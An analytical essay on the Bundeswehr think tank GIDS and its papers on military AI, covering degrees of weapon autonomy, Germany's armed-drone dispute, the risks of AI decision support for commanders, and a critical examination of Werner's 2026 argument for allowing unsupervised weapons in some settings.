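# The German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies (GIDS) on military AI and autonomous weapons

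## GIDS, the degrees of weapon autonomy, and the German dispute over armed drones

The German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies (GIDS) is a research institute of the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, in Hamburg. It was founded in 2018 by the Bundeswehr Command and Staff College, which trains senior officers, and Helmut Schmidt University, one of the Bundeswehr's two universities. GIDS publishes work on strategy, sea power, Russia's war against Ukraine and, occasionally, artificial intelligence. Two of its papers on AI challenge common views in the German debate. In *Wars without LAWS*, Klaus (2022) argues that software which advises commanders could do more damage than weapons that pick their own targets. In *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?*, Werner (2026) rejects any rule that a human must always control or supervise a weapon. Both arguments depend on terms for how much a weapon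 does by itself, and both follow a ten-year dispute over armed drones that shaped how German politicians talk about the subject.

### The institute and its papers

GIDS's leaflet *A Bundeswehr Think Tank* (2024) says the institute's task is to advise decision-makers in the armed forces and the federal government. The college and the university lead it jointly. The defence ministry also has some influence. According to GIDS's *The Advisory Board*, the institute can call on a board of civilian and military experts, chosen in agreement with the ministry, for advice, particularly on publications. GIDS is therefore closer to the ministry than an ordinary university department is, although its papers do not bind the ministry.

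GIDS publishes most of the papers in series of short texts. #GIDSstatement covers current security policy, #GIDSresearch contains short studies, #GIDSessay contains pointed opinion pieces, and #GIDSfacts provides background for public debate. Longer work appears in GIDS Analysis. #GIDSrecom, which contains recommendations for the ministry, is internal.

The statements and research papers carry a notice that each "reflects the authors' opinion and does not necessarily represent the position of GIDS". Because the public papers give only their authors' views, and outsiders cannot see what the institute recommends to the ministry in #GIDSrecom, nobody outside can report "the GIDS position" on autonomous weapons. The notice applies even to the leadership's papers. Burkhard Meißner, whom GIDS has listed as responsible for the university's side of the institute, co-wrote a defence of armed drones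 in 2020 that carries the same notice.

The institute has published only a few papers on drones, AI and autonomy. Two statements of June 2020 deal with armed drones: Franke and Scheidt (2020), in *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte*, work through the objections one at a time, and Bayer and Meißner (2020), in *Bewaffnete Drohnen*, set out to refute them. Klaus followed in May 2022 and Werner in June 2026. Much of the rest concerns Ukraine. GIDS's list of papers includes one on General Valerii Zaluzhnyi's idea of using drones to break the positional war, one on Ukrainian drone innovations and their limits, and one on defending ships against unmanned boats. A volume of GIDS Analysis also contains a study of the medical and ethical problems of moving wounded soldiers in autonomous vehicles. *Master and Servant*, a survey of defence AI in Germany by Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky (2023), comes from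 the Defense AI Observatory, a different project at Helmut Schmidt University, though it is easily mistaken for a GIDS paper.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually classify weapons by what they leave for a human to do, and Werner describes the common three-level version. With a human in the loop, the machine may search for targets, but a person must approve each attack. Werner's example is a drone that searches for targets by itself but cannot fire until someone authorises it to. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can overrule it at any time. Air defence systems often work this way. With a human out of the loop, the machine finds and attacks targets without supervision after its release.

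A well-known weapon of this last kind is the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal and then dives into the radar. Franke and Scheidt trace it to an anti-radar drone that the Bundeswehr was developing until the project ended with the Cold War. Israel Aerospace Industries took over the design and turned it into the Harpy.

The three levels are a rough guide at best. Werner points out that they are not a standard, and that the British defence ministry and the American standards institute NIST both use ten-step scales. When he maps the three levels onto such a scale, "in the loop" matches step 0 and "out of the loop" matches step 10. "On the loop" covers steps 1 to 9, where the human share of the work falls from 95 per cent to 6, so the label is little help in judging how much a human does in operating any particular weapon.

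A weapon's age doesn't show how autonomous it is either. Werner lists modern torpedoes, smart artillery shells, guided missiles and warship combat systems, which include the American Aegis system. Depending on their mode of operation, these weapons can identify and attack ships, tanks, aircraft or incoming missiles without human involvement, and could do so before the current wave of AI, though they cannot learn. A crew can set a ship's defences to wait for approval or to fire without it, so the level of autonomy depends on how the weapon is being used at the time, and an inspector could not determine it from the hardware.

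The most thorough German treatment of the problem is *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment that Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl wrote for the Bundestag. They found no precise definition of an autonomous weapon that everyone accepts. They attribute this to governments, which assume that the definition will determine which weapons a treaty bans or regulates and so propose definitions that suit their interests. Grünwald and Kehl instead describe an autonomous weapon as one that carries out its orders with little or no human control and can respond sensibly to unforeseen events in a complex, changing environment. By that standard, no fully autonomous weapon existed in 2020. A looser and more common definition requires only that a weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Harpy clearly meets this definition, as do some torpedoes.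 Much of the disagreement about whether "killer robots" already exist arises because people use different definitions.

### Meaningful human control and the law of war

People care about the human's place in the loop mostly for legal and moral reasons. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, gives those who plan and carry out attacks three basic duties. They must distinguish between military targets and civilians, and fire only at military targets. They must hold back if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. And they must take precautions, such as checking the target and choosing a means of attack that spares civilians as far as possible. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges states to examine, before any war begins, whether a new weapon would be lawful to use.

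According to Klaus, a principle such as proportionality requires attackers to be able to show that they decided to the best of their knowledge and conscience. A person must therefore have known something about the target and weighed that knowledge.

Grünwald and Kehl consider the formula "human in the loop" far too crude to settle who authored an action, and who answers for it, when people work with increasingly clever machines. An operator who presses a button because a screen shows the word "target" is still in the loop. Many campaign groups and a number of states therefore call for a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". The Bundestag report sets three conditions for it. The human operator must have adequate information about the purpose, effects and context of the attack when planning and assessing it. A human must start the attack by a deliberate act. And it must be possible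 to hold the people who planned and carried out the attack accountable for its consequences.

The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty clause on weapons reviews, was already using the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Werner traces it to a 2015 open letter in which AI researchers called for a ban on offensive weapons beyond such control, but the phrase was already in use, and the letter brought it to a wider public.

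The United States has never liked the term. Its diplomats have preferred "appropriate levels of human judgement", arguing that less human involvement is sometimes better because a machine can be faster and more precise. Even among supporters, much of the term's meaning remains unsettled. One condition, for example, is that a human must start the attack. A Harpy meets it if the attack begins when soldiers launch the drone towards a stretch of coast, but not if it begins when the drone picks a radar and dives. The three conditions do not define when an attack begins, which leaves the status of many modern weapons unclear.

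### The dispute over armed drones

Germans first argued about these questions over armed drones, which are not autonomous weapons. The Bundeswehr has flown drones since 1972, but only unarmed ones. From 2010 the air force leased the Israeli Heron 1 for Afghanistan. Franke and Scheidt write that in the later years of that mission, no German patrol left camp without one overhead. The drone's operators could warn a patrol but could not fire to defend it. At least twice, armed American drones helped German soldiers.

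In 2012 the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, backed buying armed drones. The executive of the Social Democratic Party (SPD) decided against them in 2013. When the Christian Democrats and the SPD formed a government in 2018, they agreed that Germany would lease the Heron TP, which can carry weapons, and that the Bundestag would decide separately whether to arm it, after a full legal, constitutional and ethical assessment.

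The government's main argument throughout was that armed drones would protect soldiers. Franke and Scheidt explain that a drone can stay with a patrol for up to 30 hours and spot roadblocks and buried bombs. If a firefight breaks out, an armed drone is already there, whereas a jet usually is not. Its missiles are also smaller than the standard 250-kilogram aircraft bomb, which is too powerful for most situations, especially when friend and enemy are close together. Opponents rarely denied the protective effect, but asked whether current missions needed it or whether allies already supplied it. Two American veterans of the drone programme, whose report Attac (2020) publicised, proposed firing missiles from the ground at targets marked by an unarmed drone. They thought this would protect soldiers better and cause less hatred than an armed drone hovering overhead for days. Their proposal accepts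 the need for fire support and objects only to arming the drone.

Critics' second argument was that armed drones lower the threshold for using force, because a government will strike more readily if it can do so without risking its own soldiers. Franke and Scheidt answer that drones can replace only air operations, since they cannot hold territory, are vulnerable to air defences and need crews near the theatre to launch and maintain them. They concede, citing a study, that drones make counter-terrorist operations easier and so potentially more likely, though the study found the effect on wars between states unclear. Their main reassurance is the constitutional requirement that the Bundestag approve every armed deployment abroad. Bayer and Meißner reply more briefly that the objection describes possibilities, all of which political decisions can limit.

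The constitutional requirement for a parliamentary mandate addresses only part of the worry, because it covers the decision to send soldiers on a mission but leaves individual strikes to commanders. A 2019 Left Party motion had raised the worry about commanders as well as politicians. Franke and Scheidt themselves argue that parliament should not vote on how commanders use drones within a mission, because planning and conduct belong to the executive. The best evidence on individual strikes comes from Afghanistan, where British crews used their weapons on only 7 per cent of flights. But Britain was then following a policy of zero civilian casualties, and American strikes in Pakistan, under looser rules, killed far more civilians per operation. As Franke and Scheidt say, political instructions seem to matter more than the aircraft, which is reassuring only if one trusts the people giving the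 instructions.

The last objection was that arming drones would bring fully automated weapons closer, a concern that Forum DL21 (2020), a group on the left of the SPD, described as growing among peace researchers and activists. Both GIDS papers reply that the drones in question are not fully automated weapons. Franke and Scheidt define autonomy as the ability to run the whole cycle of finding, tracking and attacking a target and checking the result without human intervention. The Heron TP, the American Reaper and the Chinese CH-4 cannot do this. Parts of their flight control are automatic, but several pilots and operators run the aircraft, and humans decide when to fire. They can call off an attack or divert a missile in flight. Because a whole operations centre can watch the video, more people take part in choosing a target than with a manned jet, whose pilot may have only seconds to decide.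 Bayer and Meißner add that automatic systems already defend ships and airspace, and that designers and operators can limit what a drone does by itself.

This is an accurate description of the Heron TP, but it is a weaker answer to people who fear a slide towards autonomous weapons, because their claim was about what comes next. Designers are free to limit automation, but they might not, because a remotely piloted aircraft depends on its radio link. If an enemy jams the link, the drone's owner has a motive to let it carry on alone. Grünwald and Kehl name speed and independence from that link as the two decisive advantages of an autonomous weapon, and they class the more automated unmanned weapons already in service as forerunners of autonomous ones.

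The Max-Planck-Institut für ausländisches öffentliches Recht und Völkerrecht's *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung*, written for a Bundestag hearing on arming drones, covered only drones under human control, not automatic weapons, and found no general ban on buying or using such drones. Opponents of armed drones, however, called them "killer robots", which, as Franke and Scheidt complain, brought in arguments from the disarmament talks on autonomous weapons. The label caught on because of how the United States had used drones. By the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count, American strikes had killed between 4,732 and 6,825 people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, countries with which the United States was not at war, and Germans came to know the armed drone chiefly as a tool for targeted killing. Humans ordered those strikes, so they are not evidence about autonomy, but they led a large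 part of the public to distrust killing at a distance by machine, whether or not a human controlled it.

The defence ministry opened a public debate on armed drones with a hearing on 11 May 2020. In IFSH's *Bald auch bewaffnete Drohnen für die Bundeswehr?* (2020), Christian Alwardt, an arms control researcher in Hamburg, called for important preconditions to be met before any vote in favour. After another hearing, in the Bundestag on 5 October, the SPD's members of the defence committee backed armed drones, but the party leadership refused in December. Norbert Walter-Borjans, one of the party's two leaders, said there had not been enough debate. Franke (2021), in *Drohnenkrieg*, reports that this astonished experts who had been discussing the issue for years. Opponents did not think the refusal was final. Drohnen-Kampagne (2021) welcomed a "provisional" no, and Frey (2021), in *Kampfdrohnen!?*,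 still expected the Bundestag to approve armed drones before the autumn election.

The SPD agreed to armed drones after the 2021 election. While it was negotiating a coalition with the Greens and the Free Democrats, AI researchers sent party leaders an appeal, printed in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021), which asked them both to stop the arming of drones and to outlaw autonomous weapons. The coalition agreement instead promised to allow armed drones under binding and transparent conditions, to protect soldiers abroad, and rejected extrajudicial killings. In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the responsible Bundestag committees approved weapons for the Heron TP, a drone that still needs a human to fire them.

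## AI that advises commanders: the 2022 GIDS paper and army practice since

Klaus published *Wars without LAWS* a month after Bundestag committees approved weapons for the Heron TP. He complains that lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) crowd other military uses of AI out of the public debate, and he fears that Western states will fall behind in developing and regulating those uses. He writes most about decision support, which is software that combines sensor and intelligence data and recommends targets or courses of action to a human.

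### The overloaded command post

Klaus starts with the staff of brigade and division headquarters. Soldiers, vehicles and bases increasingly send their positions and sightings over a shared network, and the staff must turn these reports into one picture of the battle. He writes that in large German exercises, staff often still kept that picture on paper maps with flags and felt-tip pens. Klaus had worked with the digital map software and found it clumsy. For instance, it could not properly show aircraft giving fire support. The Bundeswehr was about to introduce a battle management system that would pass on positions, enemy sightings and sensor data, but people would still have to interpret them.

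Duplicate reports make it hard to keep an accurate map of enemy forces. Three patrols might report the same tank within twenty minutes, each from a different angle. Unless somebody notices that they saw one vehicle, the map shows three, and the commander may send reserves against a force that does not exist. Even a correct map doesn't show what the enemy intends, and an opportunity may pass while the staff is still discussing it.

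Klaus thinks AI could help at every stage of this work. Software good at finding patterns could track enemy movements and infer where the main attack will come, drawing on military history and knowledge of that opponent's methods. It could combine data on terrain, weather and the state of friendly forces to propose courses of action, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. For a strike, it could calculate the time, weapon, aim point and fuse setting that would destroy the target with the least damage around it, and estimate the civilian harm. Afterwards it could assess the damage to the target and nearby buildings.

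Klaus expects software to do all this faster, more precisely and more reliably than people, because it does not tire, panic or hate. He argues that many recent attacks with disproportionate civilian losses resulted from human error, so good software could help armies obey the law of war. He adds in a footnote that software can pick up prejudices from its data. He also discusses brain-machine interfaces and extended reality (virtual or augmented displays), which could help soldiers communicate, train and recover from injury but could also overload them or expose them to cyberattack.

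### How the advice can do harm

The first of the four risks Klaus sets out is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. An enemy might deceive the software or use a new tactic that it misreads, and a staff that has come to trust the system would then follow the bad recommendation. At a headquarters, such a mistake can send whole units to the wrong place.

Staff can also lose their skills. Officers who leave the analysis to software get out of practice and cannot quickly work out their own plan when the system fails. They also lose the ability to judge whether a recommendation is any good, so the first two risks make each other worse.

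Machine-learning models often reach their results through calculations that people cannot follow, which creates a legal problem. A commander who has to show that an attack was proportionate can produce the software's recommendation but not the reasoning behind it. Klaus accepts the common assumption that more precise models are less transparent, so making a model easier to understand somewhat reduces its performance. He also insists that humans will remain responsible, and that blindly obeying the software will hardly serve as a defence. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, has a related concern. A strict planning procedure lets soldiers and the public trace how German forces reached a decision. Once software contributes to the planning, parliament and the soldiers who carry out the orders may wonder who decided.

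The last risks are cost and new weak points. An army needs specialists, supply chains and a powerful radio network to run such a system in the field. An enemy can attack the network or try to corrupt the software.

### Why advice might be worse than a weapon

Klaus concludes that an AI-supported weapon may be less worrying than AI-supported decisions on whether to use weapons. He sees the greatest danger where it is hard to tell a human decision from a machine's recommendation. Everyone knows that an autonomous weapon picks its own target, but a decision made with AI support counts as human even if the officer in the loop merely signs the order, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

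Klaus does not spell this out, but the argument is stronger because a faulty model at a headquarters can misdirect every unit under its command, while a single faulty attack drone hits one wrong target. However, a fault in software that drones share can also affect a thousand of them at once.

Klaus examines how advice fails but not how autonomous weapons do, so he can't establish which is worse. An officer can reject a bad recommendation, but nobody can call back a weapon that has lost contact. His ranking is wrong if officers usually catch the software's errors, because advice is then the safer use of AI.

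Klaus does not want armies to do without these systems. He expects politicians to find the gain in speed irresistible, and he thinks an army will need them against opponents who have them. He demands that developers build in human verification of the individual steps from the start, even if performance suffers. Fixing a model later is difficult because engineers can rarely tell which training data caused a fault, and a repair may require expensive changes to the data and the model's design.

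### Do officers check the machine?

There is little experimental evidence on soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. In most rounds, an algorithm or a human analyst then gave them a recommendation that was right or wrong at random. They could keep or change their first answer.

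The cadets switched less than two-thirds as often as the civilians, whether one uses the rates in the paper's text (6.5 and 11.6 per cent) or those in its summary tables (14 and 23 per cent). Cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). This information made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues see signs that military education produces better-judged trust in AI, though they say they cannot prove the cause.

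A simpler explanation may be that the cadets switched less because they were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The civilians managed 52 per cent, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. This explanation supports Klaus's warning about lost skills, because if competence at the task protects people from automation bias, an army that lets its officers get out of practice gives up that protection.

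Better software does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. More accurate software can still lead to fewer mistakes overall. Suppose one system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its users catch half the errors, while another is wrong in 1 per cent and its users catch none. The second causes a fifth as many mistakes. But its errors may cluster in unusual situations, such as the first appearance of a new enemy tactic, when staff who have stopped checking are least prepared.

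Human review can also introduce errors. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. The verification Klaus demands works only if the people doing it have enough time and composure.

These systems are designed to save time. Using the Maven Smart System, a targeting aid made by the American company Palantir, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the Iraq war. Much of the saving may be clerical work that can be cut without loss, but an officer still needs some minutes to judge whether expected civilian harm is excessive. If the software proposes a target every minute and each takes ten minutes to examine,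 ten officers can keep up. A single officer must either approve nine out of ten targets without examining them or slow the system down. The same limit applies to any army, although Kahn and colleagues doubt early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds for each target from the Lavender system.

Approval is therefore a real check only if the number of reviewers limits the number of attacks. Klaus considers how verification reduces a model's performance but not how much time it takes, even though he expects armies to buy these systems for their speed.

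### What the German army has planned since

The German army now wants much of what Klaus described. In March 2026, Siebold reported on the plans of the head of the army, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, in *German army eyes AI tools to expedite wartime decision-making*. Freuding, who had visited Ukrainian command posts, said the Ukrainians use four years of war data to work out how the enemy acted in similar situations and to recommend countermeasures. He expected AI to speed up work that now takes hundreds of people several days. He said AI would only advise, and decisions "will always remain with the human, with the soldier".

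Freuding's assurance is about who makes the decision. Klaus would accept it but still worry about how much of a recommendation that person has examined. The method Freuding admired could also fail in the way Klaus described, because software that relies on the enemy's past behaviour will perform poorly when the enemy does something new.

Two weeks later, the defence ministry's (BMVg) new concept for AI, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), came into force. It describes AI as a tool that supports decisions but does not make them, and its rules directly address several of the risks Klaus identified. In critical areas, staff must keep practising without AI, and the forces must develop and teach alternative procedures in case the software or the network fails. Systems must log their inputs and outputs in storage that nobody can alter, and safety-critical applications must record every step towards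 a decision.

The rules also require that users can understand the results and, where necessary, check them in detail. For routine use, staff need only be able to check that the results are plausible, which is less than the step-by-step verification Klaus wanted. This check catches recommendations that look wrong. Kahn and colleagues observe that current AI errors often look plausible, and a quick check will probably miss those. The logs cannot prevent a bad strike, though they will help investigators afterwards.

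In its concept, the ministry also tells officials to weigh the risks of not using AI, including inferiority to an enemy that does, and to avoid significantly restricting or delaying responsible use. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Mehr KI für Verteidigung und Resilienz* similarly calls for clear responsibilities and basic trust in Germany's own AI to prevent paralysis. The software is useless to an officer who distrusts every recommendation, but officers can safely trust it only if tests have shown when it fails.

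In September 2026 the Bundeswehr was evaluating 30 AI tools to speed up battlefield decisions, most of them from German companies, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the military's cyber command, hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full introduction in 2028. In April he had ruled out buying Maven for the time being. In November, hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026) reported that Germany also plans to test Ukraine's battle management system DELTA in the Bundeswehr and develop it further with its Ukrainian partners.

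The most concrete German project is Uranos KI, a reconnaissance system for watching large areas on NATO's eastern flank. The Bundestag approved the purchase in December 2025. According to *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*, which relays reporting by the newspaper Handelsblatt, the software will merge data from drones, radars and satellites into a single picture in near real time. It is meant to shorten the time between detecting a target, informing the command and possibly using a weapon.

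Airbus Defence and Space and the Munich company Helsing are building competing versions, according to osna.fm's *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System*. The news service of the London arms fair DSEI quotes the Bundeswehr as planning to buy eight complete systems at first. The 45th Armoured Brigade in Lithuania will receive them before any other brigade does. heise's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr* describes an earlier plan to deliver the system to the brigade as early as 2026. The Bundeswehr now intends to give a first version to two of its combat battalions by mid-2027.

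The same brigade is due to receive a network of AI-supported drones in 2027 that both finds and attacks targets. It includes loitering munitions, which are circling attack drones like the Harpy. SPARTANAT's *Test of an AI-powered drone network* (2026) reports that the network successfully engaged both stationary and moving targets in trials at the Ohrdruf training area. If Uranos KI feeds targets into that network, an officer will have to approve targets that one fast system supplies and another attacks, and a moving target may be gone before the officer has finished checking it.

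## Adaptive human control: the 2026 GIDS paper's case for unsupervised weapons

Werner proposes "adaptive human control", which would drop the human check on targets wherever it brings no significant advantage. He is a political scientist and reserve officer on the GIDS staff who earlier founded an initiative to protect civilians in war.

### Why Werner wants more autonomy

Werner relies on the strategist Andrew Krepinevich's theory of "revolutions in military affairs". According to this theory, a new technology transforms war only if a military's weapons, operations and organisation change with it. In the Second World War, for instance, the British navy treated its aircraft carriers as a kind of early-warning system for its battleships, while the American navy reorganised around its carriers, building groups that could attack across the Pacific.

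By this measure, Werner finds the Bundeswehr's AI systems merely evolutionary, because either a human still approves or supervises their attacks or the Bundeswehr is buying too few of them. He cites the navy's plan for three large missile ships that may sail without a crew. He thinks three are too few to matter, and that an uncrewed ship is more or less useless if it cannot navigate and defend itself after losing its radio link. He sees ethical reservations as a main reason for German caution and devotes the longest part of his paper to ethics.

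He illustrates the idea with a fictional Russian attack on the Baltic states. A largely unmanned German force flies in behind the Russian lines to tie down troops there. A commander travels with the machines and supervises them. If the commander and the deputies can no longer do this, someone further away takes over by radio. If that link fails too, the machines finish the mission alone, attacking only inside a kill box, a three-dimensional target area that planners set in advance. The software picks the individual targets throughout, but at this last stage no one can stop an attack.

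That step depends on whether the radio links work, but a jammed link does not show that the machines can tell soldiers from civilians. Werner simply assumes a force that complies with the law of war. Under his own rule, the Bundeswehr could not take that step on land today.

### The rule

Under adaptive human control, people control or supervise a weapon only where this makes operational sense and only as long as it brings a significant advantage. Werner would already allow level 3, with the human out of the loop, in closed-off areas on or under the sea, in the air and in space, because he expects only combatants to be there in wartime. On land, including in cities, he would allow it "then and only then" if machines comply with the law of war better than humans do.

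Starting at sea and in the air is reasonable. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, also proposed trying autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, and named underwater warfare and air defence. But civilians can be in the air too, as they were when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, and the law protects shipwrecked sailors even though they are combatants. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the area is closed off and how well the weapon can recognise a life raft.

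Werner wants this rule to replace meaningful human control, which he understands as a principle that permits levels 1 and 2 (a human in or on the loop) and always forbids level 3. He objects to making that ban permanent. He argues that soldiers misjudge, panic and tire, with little prospect of improvement, whereas machines will get better. In his view, permanently requiring a human in or on the loop would therefore cause deaths for the sake of an ideal human who does not exist in war, and the person in the loop would be a placeholder.

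Werner defines meaningful human control more rigidly than necessary. The conditions in the Bundestag's technology assessment were an informed operator, a deliberate human start and someone to hold accountable. A commander who sends a weapon into a well-studied kill box could arguably meet all three. Werner is also too generous to levels 1 and 2, where he considers human control meaningful because a person has the last word, since the same is true of Klaus's officer who merely signs the order.

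### Objections to killing by machine

Werner takes six objections to unsupervised weapons, and most of his answers to them, from Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, thinks critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly and stays calm. Several of those critics replied in the Harvard National Security Journal in May 2025.

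Many people object to handing a machine the decision to kill. Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the result "death by algorithm". In an earlier essay, which Heller quotes, Heyns demanded that a human "decide afresh" each time whether to use force. Werner follows Heller in replying that the people who gave the machine its targeting rules have already decided to kill, and that the machine applies those rules without deciding anything.

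This is true of the type of target, but Heyns was asking about the individual case. Someone who launches a weapon against enemy vehicles in an area has not considered the vehicle that turns up an hour later with a family sheltering behind it. Werner himself describes the human intention at level 3 as abstract, and he warns elsewhere that AI can behave in ways its developers neither programmed nor intended. Such unpredictability makes it harder to call each attack a human decision.

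Another objection is that killing ought to weigh on the killer, and a machine feels nothing. Werner answers that infantry in close combat have no time to reflect, that most casualties in Ukraine come from weapons that work at a distance, and that some users of these weapons even enjoy the killing because it resembles a video game. He adds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may still suffer for it afterwards. But if distance has already weakened the inhibition against killing, that is a poor reason to remove the rest of it. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, object that machines have no conception of the value of life. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that Schwarz and Renic never explain why this would make war more violent.

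Werner rejects the idea that honourable killing requires personal risk. He regards it as a relic of medieval chivalry and points out that commanders have a duty not to endanger their soldiers needlessly. A stronger version of the objection, also used by opponents of armed drones, is that governments that risk fewer soldiers may go to war more readily. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection, though he says it applies to most modern weapons. Werner leaves it off his list of six objections and later dismisses it in two sentences. He says that Germany's constitution forbids wars of aggression, and that democratic societies would accept only a defensive war while long-range weapons still threatened their civilians. This may reassure Germans about their own government, but states without such a constitution could also adopt these weapons.

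The dignity objection is that autonomous weapons reduce their victims to data. Werner replies that armies have long treated enemy soldiers as data points. He admits that there are good reasons to criticise this practice, but if so, its long history doesn't justify it. He cites Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who published a 2019 article subtitled "Put Human Dignity First". In the passage that Heller quotes, they demand that humans make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield "always and in principle". Putting dignity first makes sense for opponents of these weapons, because objections based on machine errors get weaker as the machines improve.

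Anyone who holds to the principle would have to reject an autonomous weapon even if it killed fewer civilians, and so accept the additional deaths. Heller finds that indefensible. Werner agrees with him but concedes that no argument can refute the principle, which he calls a matter of belief.

Werner answers the objection that machines lack compassion by noting that they also lack rage and fear. He cites the massacre of Ukrainian civilians at Bucha as proof that human feeling does not guarantee protection. He also fears that a country's defence could collapse if its soldiers spared large numbers of enemies whom they could lawfully kill. But Bucha does not show that machines are preferable, because a soldier can refuse an order to shoot civilians, whereas a weapon will attack them if its operators have entered them as targets.

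Machines are not free of human prejudice either. Bo (2025), an expert on international criminal law at the Asser Institute, points out in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that people choose the data and define what counts as a target. Bo gives the example of systems in which regularly changing one's phone number, combined with other indicators, can make a person a "combatant". Software can spread a prejudice further than a soldier acting in one place, because it applies it to everyone in the database.

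### Who answers for a machine's mistake

The remaining objection, which critics call the accountability gap, is that nobody may be held responsible for an unlawful attack. The law on war crimes mainly punishes intended harm, and a commander who launches a well-tested weapon that unexpectedly hits a school did not intend to hit it. Programmers, testers and officers will all have contributed, so investigators may be unable to trace the failure to any one of them.

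Werner, again following Heller, answers that the gap already exists. A soldier can kill civilians through an unavoidable error and bear no guilt, and soldiers are not fully predictable either. He also thinks it unlikely that a NATO army would field a weapon that had failed its tests, or that a commander would keep using one after it had broken the law.

Bo accepts that the gap exists but sees no reason to tolerate it. She suspects that armies use the word "mistake" to cover up failures of the whole targeting process, and AI adds more steps at which something can go wrong. She also warns against blaming whoever was nearest when something went wrong, as in some aviation cases where responsibility stayed with the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She expects courts to focus less on whether somebody intended the harm and more on whether they could have foreseen the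 risk. With some kinds of AI, it may be impossible to establish what caused the harm.

Werner's remedy is to reverse the burden of proof. After a suspected breach of the law of war, soldiers, commanders, manufacturers and developers would have to show that they never knew of circumstances that could have contributed to it. In criminal trials, this would conflict with the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, because Article 67 protects defendants from any such reversal. It could work in claims for compensation, but it would still reward ignorance, since a manufacturer that tested less would know less. Manufacturers would find it harder to evade a duty to prove that they had tested properly.

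Heller also speaks of a burden of proof, but his applies before an autonomous weapon is used. A state must first show that, in the situation concerned, the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. This could prevent harm, while Werner's reversal of the burden applies only after harm has occurred.

### Supreme emergency

Werner also makes an argument that does not depend on how well the machines perform. He thinks a Russian attack on NATO would very probably be a "supreme emergency", a term he takes from the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In such an emergency, a defending state may override moral duties that normally bind it. He concludes that the Bundeswehr could then justifiably use level 3 weapons, even if they killed every enemy soldier the law allows it to kill.

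Walzer's exception is narrower than this. The danger must be imminent as well as extreme, and his main example is Britain when it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany. Werner admits that introducing autonomous weapons is a medium- to long-term matter, but he argues that the Russian threat is lasting too. The best support for extending the exception to a lasting threat is Walzer's own view that nuclear deterrence had made supreme emergency a permanent condition. Werner doesn't use this view, and it concerns the threat of nuclear destruction.

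Werner also writes that an emergency activates a "sliding scale", which lets the defending state override its duties. Walzer rejects the sliding scale, under which a state with a more just cause may break more rules, because he thinks it gradually erodes them. He wants states to keep the rules until they face imminent catastrophe. Werner also holds that an act of aggression puts every enemy soldier in the wrong, whereas Walzer regards the soldiers of both sides as moral equals because they are not responsible for their governments' decision to go to war.

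Werner probably does not need to invoke Walzer. He insists that the weapons would stay within the law of war. If they are also morally acceptable, Germany could use them without an emergency, and if they violate human dignity, an emergency could excuse their use only while it lasted.

### Afghanistan and Lavender

To support his case about performance, Werner writes that misidentification accounted for 50 to 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan. He also writes that 90 per cent of the recommendations from Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected militants as targets, were correct. He thinks that if these figures are right, if soldiers tend towards automation bias and if the trend holds, anyone who judges by consequences must clearly prefer level 3.

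The Afghan figure is a share of civilian victims, while the Lavender figure is a share of recommendations. Suppose soldiers carry out 1,000 attacks and pick the wrong target in ten of them, killing ten civilians. Another ten civilians die as bystanders in attacks on genuine targets. Misidentification then accounts for 50 per cent of the civilian deaths, although the soldiers identified 99 per cent of their targets correctly. The soldiers in Afghanistan could therefore have been far more accurate than Lavender.

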